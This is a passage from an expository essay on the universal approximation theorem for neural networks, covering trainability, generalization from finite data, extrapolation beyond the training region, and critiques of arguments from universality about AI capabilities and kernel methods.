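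His main theorem is that for every finite d, every probability distribution of targets and every ε > 0, there is a smooth model with only two parameters that learns a random target with probability greater than 1 − ε. One parameter is not enough when d ≥ 2, because the targets that a one-parameter model can learn have total volume zero.

The construction divides the space of targets into ever smaller boxes. One of the two parameters keeps increasing during training, and as it increases, the model moves towards the right box at each level. Yarotsky had to design the model for this purpose by an infinite procedure, and no single elementary formula expresses it. He proved that models built from elementary functions cannot achieve the same result unless they use sines or cosines with unbounded arguments.

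Even this model fails on many targets. Whenever W is less than d, the targets that a model cannot learn are dense. Suppose W = 2 and d = 3, and consider all targets on a sphere of radius 1. At any given time in training, the two parameters depend continuously on the target. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map from a sphere to the plane takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. So at every moment, two opposite targets give the same parameters and the same output, which is at least 1 away from one of them. Since the error for each target never increases and the sphere is compact, the error cannot tend to zero for every target on the sphere.

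The argument also works when d is infinite, as for functions on a continuous region. It then applies to any sufficiently smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, however large. But its practical force is limited because it also works for tiny spheres, where the unavoidable error may be tiny too. The obstacle disappears for models with W ≥ d. For example, a linear model with d parameters can learn every target.

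### Compiled and trained networks

A direct way to look for a gap between what a network can represent and what it can learn is to write down weights that solve a task and then see whether training finds any as good. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) did this for graph algorithms with graph attention networks, in which each node of a graph repeatedly updates its state using information from its neighbours. Their compiler translates a program into the network's weights without training.

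They trained networks on three graph algorithms: breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level; depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before turning back; and Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, and the test graphs were larger. The table shows the average accuracy with its standard deviation, and the accuracy of the best run.

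| Algorithm | Average test accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% ± 7.2% | 99.7% |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6% ± 6.0% | 92.2% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% ± 3.5% | 21.0% |

A compiled network carries out its algorithm exactly, so its accuracy is 100%. For Bellman–Ford, a compiled network needs only about 500 parameters, while the trained networks had about five million and still made errors. However, Saldyt and Kambhampati modified the architecture to make compilation easier, for example by including edge information in the nodes' states.

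The proposed explanation is that gradient descent favours algorithms that many processors could run in parallel. Breadth-first search allows this, and depth-first search apparently does not. In tests of two other explanations, making the intermediate steps of breadth-first search as long as those of depth-first search lowered its accuracy only to 92.9%, and simplifying the steps of depth-first search left its accuracy at 11.7%.

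The evidence for a gap is strongest for Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search, because the paper presents compiled programs only for these two. Without a compiled network for depth-first search, its low score doesn't prove that the architecture could do better. All three algorithms reached about 99% on graphs of the sizes used in training, so training found weights that fit the data but don't carry out the algorithm on larger graphs.

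### Why wide networks are easier to train

Hardness results for small networks say little about wide ones, and a short calculation shows how much width can help. Suppose that the weights and biases of the N hidden units stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. Let r be the list of errors on n samples. Under gradient flow on the total squared error, these errors change at the rate

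dr/dt = −2Kr, where K_ij = Σ σ_k(x_i) σ_k(x_j), summed over the hidden units k,

and σ_k(x) is the output of unit k. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, the total squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−4λt). This λ is positive exactly when the hidden units can reproduce every list of n values at the samples. With randomly drawn weights and biases, n or more logistic units can do this with probability 1 if the samples are distinct. A wide enough network therefore reaches zero training error from any starting values of its output weights, although a very small λ makes this slow.

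The neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends this calculation to networks in which training adjusts all the weights. If the network is very wide and its weights have the right scale, each weight moves so little that the matrix corresponding to K hardly changes. Training then behaves like a linear problem and provably reaches low error. However, the hidden units stay close to their random starting values, so the theory doesn't explain how networks learn useful hidden units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) also notes this limitation.

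Mean-field theory, which several groups developed at about the same time, scales the network differently. The output is the average of the contributions of the m hidden units, and each unit's weights and bias can change a lot during training. As m grows, the units approach a continuous distribution over weights and biases. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved that if this distribution initially covers all possible weights and biases and gradient flow converges, it converges to the lowest possible loss.

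Cybenko's discriminatory property helps to explain why. Adding a hidden unit with a small output weight changes the squared loss in proportion to the integral of the unit's output times the network's current error. The error defines a signed measure, so by the discriminatory property it must be zero if this integral is zero for all weights and biases. So while any error remains, adding some hidden unit would reduce it. An infinitely wide network already has units with nearly those weights and biases, and training increases their output weights. A finite network may not have such units, and training can stop at a bad minimum.

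*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends the theorem of Chizat and Bach to more activation functions, to networks with several outputs and to a single attention layer of a transformer. The result still holds only if gradient flow converges. That condition fails for a logistic network and a target that jumps, because a distribution of units with finite average squared weights computes a continuous function, which cannot match the jump exactly. Steeper units always do better, so gradient flow has no best distribution to converge to.

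Results for networks of finite width are narrower. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) proves that ordinary gradient descent with small steps converges fast if the initial weights satisfy a certain condition, but its networks have no activation function, so they compute only linear functions. Brand and colleagues show how to enlarge any ReLU architecture of constant size, without adding layers, into one that can represent every function the original can and that an algorithm can train optimally in polynomial time. They replace each hidden unit that feeds several others with a separate copy for each connection. Their algorithm isn't gradient descent, and it is far too slow for large networks.

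In practice, wide networks train well. Networks with far more parameters than samples can fit arbitrary training data with zero error, and *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (2022) describes them as much easier to train than smaller ones. Martinelli and colleagues cite work in which even a few extra hidden units made training much easier. No theory yet covers this success in general, and Petit and colleagues write that a global theory for finite nonlinear networks from arbitrary starting points "remains elusive". Bad local minima exist even when the inputs follow a normal distribution and the target is itself a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

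## What finite data and a bounded region leave undetermined

Even perfect training only makes a network match its target at the training samples. Cybenko's Theorem 2 instead starts from the value of the target f at every point of the unit cube, and the network's weights may depend on all of these values. The staircase for x² uses only 20 values of the target, but it also needs a bound on the slope to limit the error between steps. A training set contains finitely many values and no such bound.

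### Fitting any n points exactly

By Theorem 2.5 of Hornik and colleagues, n hidden units can reproduce any n values at n different points, as in the earlier example with the inputs 0, 1 and 2, if the squashing function Ψ actually reaches 0 and 1.

The first unit is always on, and each later unit adds the difference between two neighbouring values. The steepness of the later units can vary, because a unit's weighted input can rise from −M at one point to M at the next for any M with Ψ(−M) = 0 and Ψ(M) = 1.

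Logistic units never reach 0 or 1, but n of them can still fit the n points exactly. The outputs of the n units at the n points form a square matrix, with one row per point and one column per unit. As M grows, this matrix approaches one with 1s on and below the diagonal and 0s above it, which has determinant 1. So for large enough M, the output matrix has a nonzero determinant, and the n linear equations for the output weights have a solution.

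With several inputs, the construction orders the points along a suitable direction. For the four corners of the unit square, the direction (1, 2) works because x₁ + 2x₂ equals 0, 1, 2 and 3 at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The XOR values in this order are 0, 1, 1 and 0, with jumps of 1, 0 and −1, so the network is H(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − H(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3). Fitting any other four labels requires changing only the output weights.

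The construction fits all n labels even if they follow no pattern, for example if a coin toss decides whether each point is labeled 0 or 1. But if coin tosses also decide the labels of new inputs, no network can predict them correctly more than half the time on average. A training error of zero is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network will be right on new inputs. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks memorized random labels, although networks of the same kind generalized well on structured data, meaning that they predicted well on inputs outside the training set.

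### Two networks through three points of x²

Suppose the training set consists of three points of x², with values 0, ¼ and 1 at the inputs 0, ½ and 1. Let c be the cut function, which rises in a straight line from 0 at −½ to 1 at ½. The construction of Hornik and colleagues works with any M of at least ½. With M = ½ it gives the network from the one-input case that joins these points by straight lines,

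0.25 c(2x − 0.5) + 0.75 c(2x − 1.5),

and with M = 50 it gives

0.25 c(200x − 50) + 0.75 c(200x − 150).

The second network is nearly a staircase, with steep rises at 0.25 and 0.75.

| x | Target x² | Network with M = ½ | Network with M = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

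Both networks have the same width and zero training error, yet they differ by 0.30 at x = 0.8.

With one more hidden unit, networks that fit the same samples can disagree by any amount at any other input. By Theorem 2.5, for any n samples, any other input and any value, some network with n + 1 hidden units fits the samples and outputs that value at the other input. Universality therefore gives no reason to prefer one function that fits the samples over another. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish two choices in designing a learning method, which are the class of models and the way to break ties between models that fit equally well. Universality is a property of the class only.

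Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the functions that match a set of observations when there are finitely many inputs and outputs. If there are n inputs and k possible outputs, and the outputs at m of the inputs have been observed, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions match the observations. At any unobserved input, each of the k outputs occurs in equally many of these functions.

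In one example, inputs and outputs are the integers from 0 to 18, and the observed values are 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11. About 288 quintillion functions match these observations. One is x, which most people would guess and which gives 0 at 0. Another is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic modulo 19, which gives 9 at 0.

### The theory-to-practice gap

Knowing something about the target, for instance that small networks can approximate it well, might settle the question. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) and *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) measure how much this knowledge helps by comparing two rates for ReLU networks.

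- The parameter rate α describes the error that some network of a given size can reach. A target belongs to the class with rate α if, for every n, some network with at most n nonzero weights has a largest error of at most n^(−α).
- The sample rate β* describes the error that any method can reach from a given number of samples. It is the best exponent β for which some method, using only the target's values at N points, has an error of at most a constant times N^(−β) for every target in the class.

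The method may choose the sample points, use randomness and take unlimited computing time. For polynomials the two rates match, because n well-chosen samples determine n coefficients.

For networks they do not match. Let d be the number of inputs, and let ℓ* be the largest number of layers allowed, counting the output layer. If no weight exceeds 1 in size and ℓ* is at least 3, then

β* ≤ 1/p + (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊ℓ*/2⌋),

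where ⌊ℓ*/2⌋ is ℓ*/2 rounded down. The error here is the L^p distance, so p = 2 gives the root mean square error. For the largest error, the term 1/p is 0.

Take ten inputs, three layers and α = 2. The bound on β* is 0.5 + 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.567 for the root mean square error and 0.067 for the largest error. To make the error ten times smaller, one needs roughly:

| Quantity | Factor |
|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 3.2 |
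| Samples, for the root mean square error | at least 58 |
| Samples, for the largest error | at least 10¹⁵ |

A larger α, meaning that the networks improve faster with size, hardly helps, because the last two factors never fall below 46 and 10¹⁰. Grohs and Voigtlaender had already shown that the bound for the largest error is the exact rate. Their bound for the root mean square error was weaker and would require only about seven times as many samples in this example. Grohs and colleagues leave open whether their own bound is the best possible.

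The proof places a bump where no sample lies. It surrounds each of the N samples with a cube whose sides have length ½N^(−1/d). Together these cubes have a volume of at most 2^(−d), so at least half of the unit cube lies outside them. If the centre of a narrow bump g is chosen at random, then with probability at least ½ it lies outside the cubes, and g is zero at every sample.

The targets g and −g then both give N zeros, so the method returns the same answer for both, and its error for one of them is at least the size of g. The 1/p term comes from the bump's small volume. The other term appears because small networks with bounded weights must be able to approximate the bump, so a narrower bump also has to be lower.

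The theorem does not cover networks with one hidden layer, because it requires at least two. *L^p sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space* (Voigtlaender, 2022) studies the functions for which Barron's bound holds. For these functions, the root mean square error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of hidden units. The best method using m samples reaches an error of about m^(−1/2 − 1/d), apart from logarithmic factors, so having only finitely many samples does not prevent a good approximation on average.

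The largest error, by contrast, can fall much more slowly with the number of samples than with the number of units. For a smoother class of functions of d inputs, in which the wave strengths still have a finite sum after each is multiplied by the square of its frequency, n hidden ReLU units reach a largest error of order n^(−1/2 − 1/d). The best method based on m samples reaches only order m^(−2/d). With ten inputs, an error ten times smaller takes about 46 times as many units but 100,000 times as many samples.

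These rates leave out constant factors, but Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) give explicit numbers in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*. For ReLU networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 units, and weights of size at most 2, a method needs at least 10¹⁶⁰ samples to recover every such network with a largest error of 1/1024. If the error is measured as an average squared error instead, a number of samples polynomial in the number of inputs is enough.

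All these bounds describe the worst targets in a class, which are bumps that fall between the samples. If the target is known to be close to a low-degree polynomial, for example, far fewer samples can be enough. Berner and colleagues point this out, but add that deep learning practitioners don't fit a polynomial first and then convert it into a network.

### Beyond the edge of the region

Outside the region, the theorem guarantees nothing, even if the network is accurate everywhere inside it. With one input, every sigmoid unit approaches a constant far from its step, so the whole network levels off too. The 20-unit staircase for x² passes its last step at 0.95 and returns 0.9025 for every larger input, including x = 2, where the target is 4. The three-unit logistic network with small weights, which also approximates x² between 0 and 1, behaves quite differently:

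| x | Target x² | Staircase, 20 units | Small weights, 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9989 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9025 | 0.9989 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.9025 | 3.98 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.9025 | 89.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.9025 | 508.5 |

The three-unit network also levels off, but only near 509. It does better than the staircase at x = 2 because its formula isolates the quadratic term in the Taylor series of the logistic function, which keeps it close to x² far past x = 1. Samples between 0 and 1 could not show that this choice was right. If the target were x² up to 1 and stayed at 1 beyond that, the samples would be the same, but at x = 2 the staircase would be off by 0.0975 and the three-unit network by 2.98.

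With one input, ReLU networks continue in a straight line beyond their last corner, and they generally do not level off. The network ReLU(x)/2 + ReLU(x − ½) passes through the three training points of x² and gives 2.5 at x = 2.

The theorem also guarantees a network that is accurate from 0 to 100, since that interval is compact too, but the network's weights depend on the target's values up to 100. Hornik and colleagues remark that the compactness condition holds whenever the possible inputs are bounded. The condition does not require the training data to cover all of those inputs, so an application can satisfy it and still give the network inputs far from any training sample.

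### Errors on rare inputs

An average error weights the error on each input by how often that input occurs, so a rare input affects the average little, however badly the network fails on it.

Suppose 99.9% of the staircase's inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the remaining 0.1% are at x = 2. Its average error between 0 and 1 is 0.0246. The error at x = 2 is about 3.1, but this raises the average only to 0.0277. The mean squared error rises more, from 0.0011 to 0.0107, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

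A developer who estimates either average from 1,000 random test inputs may not notice anything wrong. The probability that the test set does not contain the input 2 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Similarly, a classifier with 99.9% accuracy on a test set may be wrong on every member of a group that makes up 0.1% of it.

A well-trained network can also make large errors between its samples. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a rapidly oscillating function of one input. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19. With that average, errors above 0.1 can occur on at most 2.8% of the inputs, since otherwise they alone would raise the average above 0.0028. The average does not determine where these errors occur, just as Cybenko's Theorem 3 limits the size of the misclassified set but not its location.

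This matters when the network is used on inputs that differ from those in the test. If most of these inputs fall where the network is inaccurate, its average error in use can approach its largest error. Berner and colleagues also mention security applications, such as face recognition for logging in, where an attacker can search for inputs on which the system fails.

### Why trained networks often generalize

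Trained networks still often predict well on new inputs. Universality cannot be the reason, since histograms are universal too, as Ebtekar and colleagues note. The training method, the architecture and the data must together favour some of the networks that fit the data over others.

Pakman and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the training method from the rest. They used three small image-recognition networks, two with about 76,000 weights and a wider one with about 152,000, and each weight was 1 or −1. Among all the weight settings that classify every training image correctly, they estimated how many reach each level of test accuracy. Their method is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to return to accuracy levels it has visited often. The most common level is the accuracy one should expect from a fitting network drawn at random. For their base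 network on handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%, the results were:

| Training images | Random fitting network | Gradient descent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

With 600 images, the architecture and the data alone account for a test accuracy of 75%. Gradient descent raises the accuracy further and matters most when data are scarce. Results on pictures of clothing were similar. The experiment may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. One study, which used at most 32 samples, found that randomly chosen networks that fit the training data were much worse than trained ones. Another used many more samples and found them about as good. Still, a difference remained at 600 images, and practical networks have continuous weights and far more data.

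A network chosen at random from those that fit the samples can do well because a network with many errors is unlikely to fit a large sample. If the samples are free of noise, a network that is wrong on at least a tenth of the inputs fits n random samples with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. With 600 samples, the networks that are this wrong and still fit make up, on average, at most 4 × 10⁻²⁸ of all weight settings. Even if only 10⁻²⁰ of all weight settings give networks close enough to the target to fit any sample, fewer than one in ten million random fitting networks, on average, is wrong on a tenth or more of the inputs.

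The remaining question is how large s is. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, estimate it for ReLU networks of width W and depth D, assuming that a smaller network of width w and depth d already explains the target. The large architecture contains the small network in very many versions. For example, if the weighted input of a spare unit is negative for all inputs in the region, its output is always 0, and its output weights can have any values. Madhow and Wang conclude that a random fitting network is wrong on a share of inputs of order

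wdWD/n,

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. Doubling W doubles this bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights. Their result extends a 2024 theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues, in which the weights could take only finitely many values.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change some of the training labels by a bounded amount. The fitting network must then reproduce the wrong labels, but it can do so with narrow spikes that affect few other inputs. If the adversary changes a share ε of the labels, the bound becomes of order Wε for suitably deep networks, where W is the network's width. With 1% of the labels changed, the bound is useful only if the network is much narrower than 100 units.

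The theorem assumes that a small network explains the target. Coin-toss labels do not satisfy this assumption, and a perfect fit to them has no predictive value, as in the first example of this section. Some evidence suggests that architectures favour simple functions. Pakman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues in which networks with random weights computed simple functions much more often than complex ones. When the researchers weakened this preference, the networks generalized worse.

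Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that stop there. In classical learning theory, a theorem guarantees that if a class of models is simple enough, the error on new inputs will be close to the training error. In the newer explanations, an individual fitting model counts as simple, for example because its weights are small, but no theorem links this kind of simplicity to good predictions unless the target is also assumed to be simple in the same sense. Madhow and Wang prove such a link for random fitting networks, but only by making this assumption.

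Ebtekar and colleagues apply their counting argument to a sequence of whole tasks and find that, without some prior preference, success on past tasks leaves every possibility open for the next one. They propose favouring functions that short programs can compute given all the information already available. No computer can carry out this method exactly, and they say the evidence that modern AI systems approximate it is preliminary.

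Whether a preference for gentle slopes selects the better of the two networks depends on the target. For x², it selects the network with M = ½, which is the better approximation. A staircase with jumps at 0.25 and 0.75 would give the same three samples, so the preference would select the same network, but that network would be the worse approximation.

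## Arguments that start from universality

Many networks fit the same samples, and universality does not determine which one training finds. People have still used universality to argue about why networks fail, what they can learn, whether machines can match human intelligence, and why networks outperform other methods.

### Failures and flukes

Hornik and colleagues began their 1989 paper by asking whether the successes of neural networks reflected a deep ability to approximate or were "merely flukes" produced by selective reporting and a lucky choice of problems. They concluded that the successes reflect the networks' universal approximation capabilities, and that any failure in an application must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target.

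The claim about failures follows by elimination. If the right output is a measurable function of the input, a network with enough hidden units and suitable parameters comes close to it. A failure in this case means either that the network has too few hidden units or that good parameters exist and the learning procedure did not find them. Universality rules out the kind of obstacle that Minsky and Papert found in perceptrons with restricted predicates, where no weights could decide whether a figure is connected.

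The argument by elimination assumes that closeness in measure is good enough. Some applications need the largest error to be small, and then a failure can have a fourth cause, which is that no network of this kind can approximate the target that well. For example, if the target is 1 inside a disc and 0 outside it, a logistic or threshold network with one hidden layer has a largest error of at least ½, whatever its width or training.

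"Inadequate learning" also covers different problems, such as poor optimization, too little data, and training data unlike the inputs the network later receives. A lookup table can fail for much the same reasons (wrong entries, too few cells or no deterministic relation), so the list doesn't help in choosing between a network and a table.

The claim about successes does not follow from density. Suppose a learning method uses networks with one input and places a narrow spike at each training example, so that the output is right there and almost exactly 0 everywhere else. The method draws on a universal class of networks, but on new inputs its output is right only where the target happens to be 0, so any success there is luck. Conversely, networks with the activation function z² are not universal, but they can succeed reliably. With two inputs, they compute exactly the polynomials of degree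 at most 2, which have six coefficients. Six suitably placed samples of xy determine all six coefficients, so a z² network that fits these samples multiplies correctly everywhere.

Repeated success on problems and data that nobody picked to suit the network would be evidence that its successes were not flukes. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White knew that learning needed its own theory, and pointed to White's results based on the "method of sieves". This method limits the network's width and raises the limit as the number of examples grows, slowly enough to avoid overfitting. The fitted networks approach the target as the number of examples tends to infinity. This is better evidence than density that the successes are not flukes, but it doesn't show how well a network does with the data actually available.

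### From "any task is a function" to "networks can learn any task"

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen writes that almost any process can be thought of as computing a function. His examples include naming a piece of music from a short sample and describing the plot of a film from its video file. He concludes that networks can do these things in principle, and treats learning algorithms as a separate matter.

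Others have gone further. Rational Animations' *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* (2025) is a video about the risks of advanced AI, which the channel produced with the campaign group ControlAI. According to the script in *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the narrator says that principles of computation suggest that a large enough AI model should be able to do any intellectual task humans can do. The universal approximation theorem appears on screen at that moment. Written out in full, an argument from the theorem to learning would be:

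1. Every intellectual task is a function from inputs to outputs.
2. A large enough network can approximate every function.
3. Therefore a large enough network can perform every task.
4. Therefore training can produce a network that performs every task.

Step 2 needs a continuous function on a bounded region. Tasks on digital inputs of limited length meet this condition because they have finitely many possible inputs, and every function on finitely many points extends to a continuous function on a cube that contains them. For example, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 bytes. When a task has no length limit, the theorem does not provide a single network for all inputs. For adding two whole numbers, it provides one network for numbers of up to 100 digits and another for numbers of up to 101 digits, whereas the ordinary written method of addition works for numbers of any length.

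Step 3 is true only if "large enough" has no practical limit. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) counts 2^(2ⁿ) functions that take n yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Specifying a typical one takes about 2ⁿ bits, which for n above 260 is more than the number of atoms in the universe. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. Because networks of feasible size are so useful, the paper infers that the functions people care about must be a tiny part of all functions. It looks for the reason partly in physics, where polynomials of low degree with few terms and many symmetries are common.

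A LessWrong commenter proposed a better basis for step 3, which is that a neural network can efficiently do anything a computer can do efficiently. Threshold units can serve as logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, H(x + y − 1.5) computes "x and y", H(x + y − 0.5) computes "x or y", and H(0.5 − x) computes "not x". A circuit with a million such gates becomes a network with a million threshold units and as many layers as the circuit has. If a feasible computation can do what a person does in some task, a feasible network can do it too. This argument doesn't use the approximation theorem, and the network generally needs many layers instead of one.

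Step 4 can fail even when a small network exists and the data are sufficient. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of 100 input bits. A network can represent it with at most 100 threshold units and a constant. There are about 10³⁰ possible subsets, too many to try one by one, but each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, for the unknown subset, so Gaussian elimination usually finds it from little more than 100 random examples. Yet *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) reports a strong belief among researchers that practical networks cannot learn parities efficiently by standard gradient-based training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares a neural network to the programming language C, which can express any computable program but leaves the programmer the hard part of finding the right one.

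Commenters on the LessWrong post objected that polynomials and sine waves are universal too, and that universality has no bearing on how well a trained model generalizes. One of the video's makers later wrote that this criticism "seems broadly correct", although the script's main author had disagreed. The narrator's statement may still be true, but it needs evidence other than the theorem.

### Machines and complex systems

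Landgrebe and Smith (2026) draw the opposite conclusion in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, dated 9 October 2026. They maintain that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, is mathematically impossible, and they answer critics who appeal to universality, the computability of physics or rising test scores.

Their argument starts from the claim that human intelligence comes from a complex system, an organism in a natural and social environment, that never settles into a stable set of states. Such systems, they write, are non-ergodic, meaning the average along one history can differ from the average over many possible histories. They illustrate this with a gamble described by Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round, because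 (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. A player who wins half the rounds loses about 5% a round on average, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, but the typical player has about 0.5% of what they started with.

Machine learning uses the error on past data to estimate the error on future data, which assumes that both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails for human intelligence and its environment, so a small error on past data does not guarantee a small error on future data.

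They answer the appeal to universality with three restrictions:

- The theorem proves that suitable parameters exist, not that training on finite data finds them.
- It applies to fixed functions on compact domains, whereas the domains of natural systems are open and keep shifting.
- It presupposes a stable mapping from inputs to outputs, which non-ergodicity calls into question.

They accept that the theorem shows that representational capacity "is not the bottleneck".

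The restriction on learning is correct, and it is enough to show that general intelligence does not follow from universality. The restriction to compact domains matters less, because a machine with limited sensor range and finite memory has a bounded set of possible inputs, however much the world changes. Those changes alter how often each input occurs, which is a problem about data. The demand for a stable mapping is also easier to meet than it seems. The same question may need different answers on different days, but the input can include the date and the earlier conversation.

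These restrictions are not enough to support Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion that machines will never have general intelligence. A theorem that leaves learning open doesn't show whether learning will succeed or fail. Similarly, neither the staircase nor the three-unit network for x² has any guarantee outside the interval from 0 to 1, yet at x = 2 only the staircase is far off.

Non-ergodicity alone does not close this gap. Wealth in Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, but an observer soon learns the two factors and their frequencies, and can then calculate the probability of any level of wealth after any number of rounds. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the simple example does not generalize to real complex systems. Their argument then depends on the premise that these systems lack patterns a machine could learn, which no theorem about networks can establish because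 it is a claim about the world.

Changing conditions alone cannot defeat every learner, because people also have only a limited past to learn from, and Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain responds suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. They therefore need a further premise that separates brains from machines, which is that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of the brain's behaviour. They point out that an exact simulation would require the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. This is a good objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but it has little force against a machine that does the same tasks in another way, as a pocket calculator does arithmetic.

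Finding out what trained models can do takes evidence, and Landgrebe and Smith criticize the tests used to gather it. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorized answers raise a score, while faulty tests lower it. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a compromised test does not show that models lack the ability being tested.

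A model cannot have memorized the answer to an open research problem, because nobody has published one. In October 2026, the blog *Computational Complexity* reported that OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic published a second refutation. One of Anthropic's Claude models had found the core algorithm for the second. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is what they call a logic system, meaning one that explicit equations can describe. But they also predict that machines will be unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". The proof of a new result is such a sequence, so the two refutations count against this prediction.

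### Why networks beat other methods

Another commenter on LessWrong was surprised by how many people in machine learning seem to think that the universal approximation theorem explains why deep learning works. Berzal (2026) is more careful in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, writing that the theorems justify the view that networks are powerful enough to model complex, nonlinear phenomena, but that they guarantee nothing about efficiency, training or generalization. Universality could explain why networks do better than other methods only if the other methods lacked it.

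Universality is common among methods of approximating functions. Polynomials, sums of sine and cosine waves, and fine enough lookup tables can all approximate every continuous function on a compact set. *Polynomial Regression As an Alternative to Neural Nets* (2018) notes that networks and polynomials share this property, and turns instead to how networks fit data.

Many kernel methods are universal too. A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two inputs, and the method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

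Σ c_i k(x, x_i), summed over the training inputs x_i.

*Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström Method* (2021) defines a kernel as universal if the space of functions it generates is dense in the continuous functions on a compact set. The Gaussian kernel, which is e^(−(x − y)²/2) for one input and a length scale of 1, is universal. Polynomial kernels such as (1 + xy)² are not, because they generate only polynomials of limited degree, as do networks with the activation function z².

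The samples of x² in the previous section were 0, ¼ and 1 at the inputs 0, ½ and 1. Each function in the table fits these samples exactly and comes from a universal family, which shows how little universality determines.

| Method | Value at x = 0.8 | Value at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target x² | 0.64 | 4 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 0.64 | 4 |
| Cosines, 0.375 − 0.5 cos(πx) + 0.125 cos(2πx) | 0.82 | 0 |
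| Gaussian kernel, length scale 1 | 0.67 | 1.64 |
| Kernel e^(−\|x − y\|) | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Network of two cut functions | 0.70 | 1 |

The polynomial is exact because the target is a polynomial of degree 2. If the target were the sum of cosines, the samples would be the same, but the cosines would be exact and the polynomial would be wrong by 4 at x = 2.

Karvonen and Oates (2026) point out in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* that every commonly used kernel is universal, so universality is of little use for choosing among them. They advise against the Gaussian kernel as a default. Their models estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. When the data lie only in one corner of a square region, the Gaussian kernel gives almost no uncertainty even well away from the data, while with the kernel e^(−|x − y|) the estimated uncertainty grows with distance. The Gaussian kernel's equations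 are also extremely sensitive to rounding errors. With a length scale of 2 and only 21 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, their condition number, which measures this sensitivity, exceeds 10²⁴, too large for ordinary double-precision arithmetic.

Kernel methods even have an advantage in training. Fitting the three samples with the Gaussian kernel requires solving three linear equations, which have exactly one solution, so there are no bad local minima. For this reason, *Dive into Deep Learning* calls kernel methods "way more effective" than networks with one hidden layer.

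A real difference between kernel methods and deep learning is where the features come from. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that in a kernel method a person must design the map from inputs to features, while deep learning learns a good map from data. In October 2026, Barzilai proved that learning the map can save computing time whatever the distribution of the inputs. Earlier proofs of such an advantage had assumed a specific distribution.

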